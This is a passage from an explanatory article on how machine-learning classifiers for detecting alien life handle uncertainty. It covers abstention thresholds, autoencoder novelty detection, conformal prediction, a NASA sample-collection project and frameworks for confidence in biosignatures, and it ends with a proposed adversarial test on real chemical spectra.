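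The program compares a spectrum with up to 256 known molecules that share the right chemical formula. It gives each candidate a similarity score, divides the scores by 0.003 and converts them into probabilities with the same formula that image classifiers use. For example, if three candidates had scores of 0.620, 0.617 and 0.610, the best would get a probability of 71%. With a threshold of 90%, the program would give no answer because the top two scores are too close. If the scores were 0.620, 0.605 and 0.600, the best candidate would get 99% and the program would name it.

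As with images, the program's confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. If all three scores were 0.4 lower, it would still name the best candidate with 99% confidence, even though that molecule would match the spectrum far less well. This could happen when the true molecule is not on the list, as would be the case if a detector encountered alien chemistry. In the study's tests the true molecule was always on the list, and Jürgens and colleagues leave the case where it is missing for future work.

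Letting the program decline to answer helped somewhat. The program ranked the right molecule first for only 13% of the test spectra and in its top 20 for 48%. Jürgens and colleagues added a procedure that lets a user choose a tolerable error rate. It then uses spectra of known molecules to set a threshold that should keep errors below that rate. When they allowed the top-20 list to be wrong half the time, the program could answer for 87% of the spectra. This was a modest gain, since the error rate without rejection was only about 52%. When the program had to name the exact molecule, it could meet the error limits only by declining most of the spectra.

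The researchers also tried rejecting spectra that were far from the training data, using the program's internal features to measure distance. On a scale where 0 is perfect rejection and 1 is random rejection, distance scored about 0.98 for exact identification, while simple confidence scored 0.37. Distance was therefore almost useless for identifying wrong answers. This may be partly because they had kept the test molecules structurally different from the training molecules, so nearly all of the test molecules were unfamiliar to some degree.

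### Noticing unfamiliar data

Novelty detection asks how unusual an input is without deciding what it is. A common tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a short summary and then tries to rebuild the input from it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary examples tends to rebuild unusual ones badly. For a spectrum with measurements x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> and rebuilt values y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>n</sub>, the error is

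(x<sub>1</sub> − y<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + … + (x<sub>n</sub> − y<sub>n</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

and the detector flags any spectrum with a large error.

Roman, Panek and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning*, tested the idea on simulated spectra of planets around other stars. Their autoencoder reduced 52 measurements to eight numbers. They trained it on atmospheres with almost no carbon dioxide and checked whether it would flag atmospheres rich in the gas. Methods that compared the raw spectra did much worse as the noise increased, but those that compared the eight-number summaries still worked well at noise levels realistic for a space telescope. The test was fairly easy in other respects, because the researchers left a wide gap between the "ordinary" and "unusual" atmospheres. They also had 69,099 simulated spectra, while the largest Carnegie study had 406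 real samples.

Unusual data may not be interesting. In *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra*, Suzuki (2026) applied an autoencoder to a library of stellar spectra. It flagged two carbon-rich stars, a rare kind of ageing giant, and a star whose spectrum was probably faulty because of the instrument or the data processing. On Mars, a novelty detector could flag alien life, a new kind of lifeless rock or a dirty sensor, and someone would have to find out which.

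Avida roughly illustrates what novelty detection might gain and lose. A rule that labelled a string "unknown" if it differed by more than two letters from every replicator in the training set would have rejected most of the spoofed strings and kept most of the test replicators. But if the training set had included only one of the two families of replicators, the same rule would probably have rejected much of the other family. The more closely a detector requires samples to match its training examples, the more alien life it will label "unknown".

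Novelty detection would also do little about the interference in Imran's study, which resembled the network's training signals.

### Labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction compares a new sample with a calibration set, a group of labelled examples that played no part in training. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) describes a version that can return an empty set of labels. It needs a score for how typical a sample is of each category. For category k, with n<sub>k</sub> calibration samples, the method computes

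p<sub>k</sub> = (1 + number of those samples that are no more typical than the new one) / (n<sub>k</sub> + 1),

and keeps the label k if p<sub>k</sub> is greater than a chosen error rate α. Take 99 lifeless calibration samples and an α of 0.05. The label "not living" stays in the set if at least five of the 99 look as strange as the new sample, or stranger.

A life detector of this kind has four possible answers: "living", "not living", both labels or neither. Both means the evidence is ambiguous, and neither means the sample resembles nothing in the calibration set. If new samples come from the same source as the calibration samples, the answer will include the correct label at least 95% of the time, whatever classifier is used.

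The condition about the source is the weak point for space missions. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, measured what happens when it fails. They predicted how readily drug-like molecules dissolve in fat, using a form of the method that gives a range instead of a set of labels. They aimed for 90% of the ranges to contain the true value. All the test molecules had core structures absent from the training data. When the calibration molecules shared core structures with the training data, 84.1% of the ranges contained the true value, compared with 90.4% when the calibration molecules also had new core structures.

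The guarantee can therefore be restored only with labelled examples of the new material, which for a Mars mission would mean Martian samples whose origin is already known. The guarantee does not always fail, however. In a second task, predicting whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain, the method stayed above its target with either calibration set.

Srivastava and Kassetty also found that the system's predictions tended to be most uncertain for molecules whose closest matches in the training data had conflicting values, rather than for molecules with unfamiliar structures. Once they accounted for the conflicting values, the association between uncertainty and unfamiliarity almost vanished. They tested one type of model on two tasks, so this may not hold generally, but it is a reason to doubt that a detector's uncertainty estimates will be highest for alien chemistry.

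Conformal prediction also depends on how typicality is scored. If a developer used the Avida network's own confidence as the score, a spoofed string with a confidence near 1 would look like a highly typical replicator, and conformal prediction would keep that label.

### A thousand samples

Scharf leads a five-year, $5 million NASA project with Michael Wong of Carnegie Science, the lead author of the 2025 study of ancient rocks. According to Carnegie Science's *Teaching A.I. to Detect Life*, the team will profile at least 1,000 samples, from meteorites to fossils and living organisms. Wong's colleagues at Carnegie will lead the data collection, and partners including Johns Hopkins, Caltech and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center will contribute instruments and expertise. The team will then train classifiers on the results, recommend instruments for future missions, and share the samples and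 data with other researchers.

The number of lifeless calibration samples limits how strict a conformal detector can be. With n of them, p for the label "not living" cannot fall below 1 / (n + 1), so α cannot usefully be smaller than that. The 77 abiotic samples in the 2025 study would allow an α of about 1.3% even if every one were available for calibration. With 500 lifeless samples, it could be about 0.2%. If one new sample in a hundred were living and the detector still found 90% of those, its positive labels would be correct about 41% of the time with an α of 1.3% and 82% with an α of 0.2%. These figures are optimistic, because some samples have to be used for training and a stricter α usually means more misses. They also assume that the new samples resemble the calibration samples.

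The variety of samples probably matters more than their number. A thousand samples with few new kinds of lifeless material would give a more precise error rate for familiar material, but little information about the rate for unfamiliar material.

Kipping lists three ways to get a positive result: life, a lifeless process that produces the same signal, and a detector error. More data can reduce detector errors. It can also expose a lifeless look-alike, but only if someone collects or makes that material. If a living and a lifeless sample produce identical measurements, measuring more samples the same way will not separate them. A different measurement might, as the "off" pictures could have for the radio network. The project's plan to measure samples with several techniques is therefore at least as valuable as its sample count.

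### Independent checks

Adami's own remedy is the independent check he described to Smith, and he wants people involved: "There needs to be a human in the loop." A person who sees only the classifier's score can judge no better than the software, so the check also needs evidence the classifier did not use. In Avida, that evidence comes from running the program. In the radio surveys, astronomers could look at the "off" recordings and observe the star again.

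Several checks together are much stronger than any one alone if they fail for different reasons. In the earlier example with one living sample in a hundred, only about 15% of the classifier's positive labels were correct. If a second test had the same error rates but independent errors, about 77% of the samples that passed both would be living. But if the same lifeless process always produced a false positive on both tests, the figure could stay near 15%.

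Astrobiologists have tried to write this kind of caution into rules. In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed a seven-level scale of confidence in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life beyond Earth*. In outline, the levels are:

1. Researchers detect a possible sign of life.
2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the signal in that environment.
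4. They show that all known non-living sources are implausible there.
5. They detect a second, independent sign of life.
6. Further observations rule out other explanations that scientists proposed after the announcement.
7. Follow-up observations find behaviour that the researchers had predicted for life in that environment.

A positive label from a classifier would reach level 1 at most, whether its confidence was 0.6 or 0.9999. Under these rules, a false positive could not become a discovery without several kinds of further work. However, the levels are not probabilities, and a claim can reach level 4 simply because nobody has yet thought of a non-biological process that could explain the evidence. Phosphine seemed to have no non-biological source on rocky planets until chemists looked for one.

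The *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) developed the proposal into a general framework for judging claims. It notes that even evidence of early life on Earth has required several measurement techniques and knowledge of the surroundings, which sometimes took researchers decades to assemble. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Detecting Extraterrestrial Life* also concludes that no realistic single method could settle the question. It finds that every method can give false positives except growing cells on a solid medium, sequencing DNA and measuring ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. These three offer little help with unfamiliar life, because growing cells requires knowing how to grow the organism, and DNA and ATP are molecules that Earth life uses.

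### Can there be enough evidence without a theory of life?

Harrison Smith and Cole Mathis doubt that extra lines of evidence will be enough for planets around other stars. In *Life detection in a universe of false positives* (2023), they argue that anything less direct than "a writhing octopus" will meet with scepticism, and that resolving this scepticism requires a theory that separates what life does from what lifeless processes can do. They make the case with an imagined "Earth 2.0", a planet that looks just like ours from a distance. Smith said in Quanta Magazine's *Doubts Grow About the Biosignature Approach to Alien Hunting* (2024) that nobody could rule out "some unknown geochemical process", even when oxygen and methane appear together. That pair is often cited as strong evidence of life because the gases destroy each other, so something must keep replacing them.

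The same article quotes Sarah Rugheimer, who studies the atmospheres of such planets and is more optimistic. She looks for ways the two gases could be produced together without life, and would be ready to celebrate if a telescope found them together. The disagreement is partly about how much a failed search for alternatives should count. Each failure makes an unknown lifeless process somewhat less likely, but how much less is hard to quantify because nobody knows how many processes remain to be tried.

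Until there is a theory, Smith and Mathis (2022) recommend looking for unambiguous signs of life through four areas of research: the principles of life on Earth, building life in the laboratory, searching the solar system, and technosignatures. Imran's results show that technosignatures can also be ambiguous when a detector discards the evidence of where a signal came from.

Scharf hopes AI might get around the lack of a theory. He imagines a model that learns the basic properties of biochemistry and organisms so thoroughly that it could recognise life even if people could not define it. If Smith and Mathis are right, this would be hard to verify, because the model could learn only from life on Earth.

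### The test on real chemical data

Gupta and Adami write that an attempt to spoof real py-GC-MS data would provide more insight than their work with Avida. No one appears to have published such an attempt as of early December 2026.

The main difficulty would be keeping the search within the range of spectra that real samples can produce. One solution would be to vary the proportions in mixtures of abiotic samples instead of altering the spectra directly. Researchers could estimate the mixtures' spectra from the data recorded for each sample, and use a hill-climbing search to adjust the proportions to raise a classifier's confidence that the mixture was biotic. They could then prepare the highest-scoring mixtures in the laboratory and run them through the instrument.

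Every ingredient would be lifeless, so any confident "biotic" label would be a false positive. Testing for this type of error would therefore not require a complete list of what is alive. If the classifier were a random forest, the search would also have to accept changes that leave the score unchanged. Finding no false positives would be weaker evidence, since other planets may have ingredients that the collection lacks. But if mixtures of ordinary meteorites and laboratory products could reliably produce false positives, Gupta and Adami's warning would apply to chemistry as well as to code.
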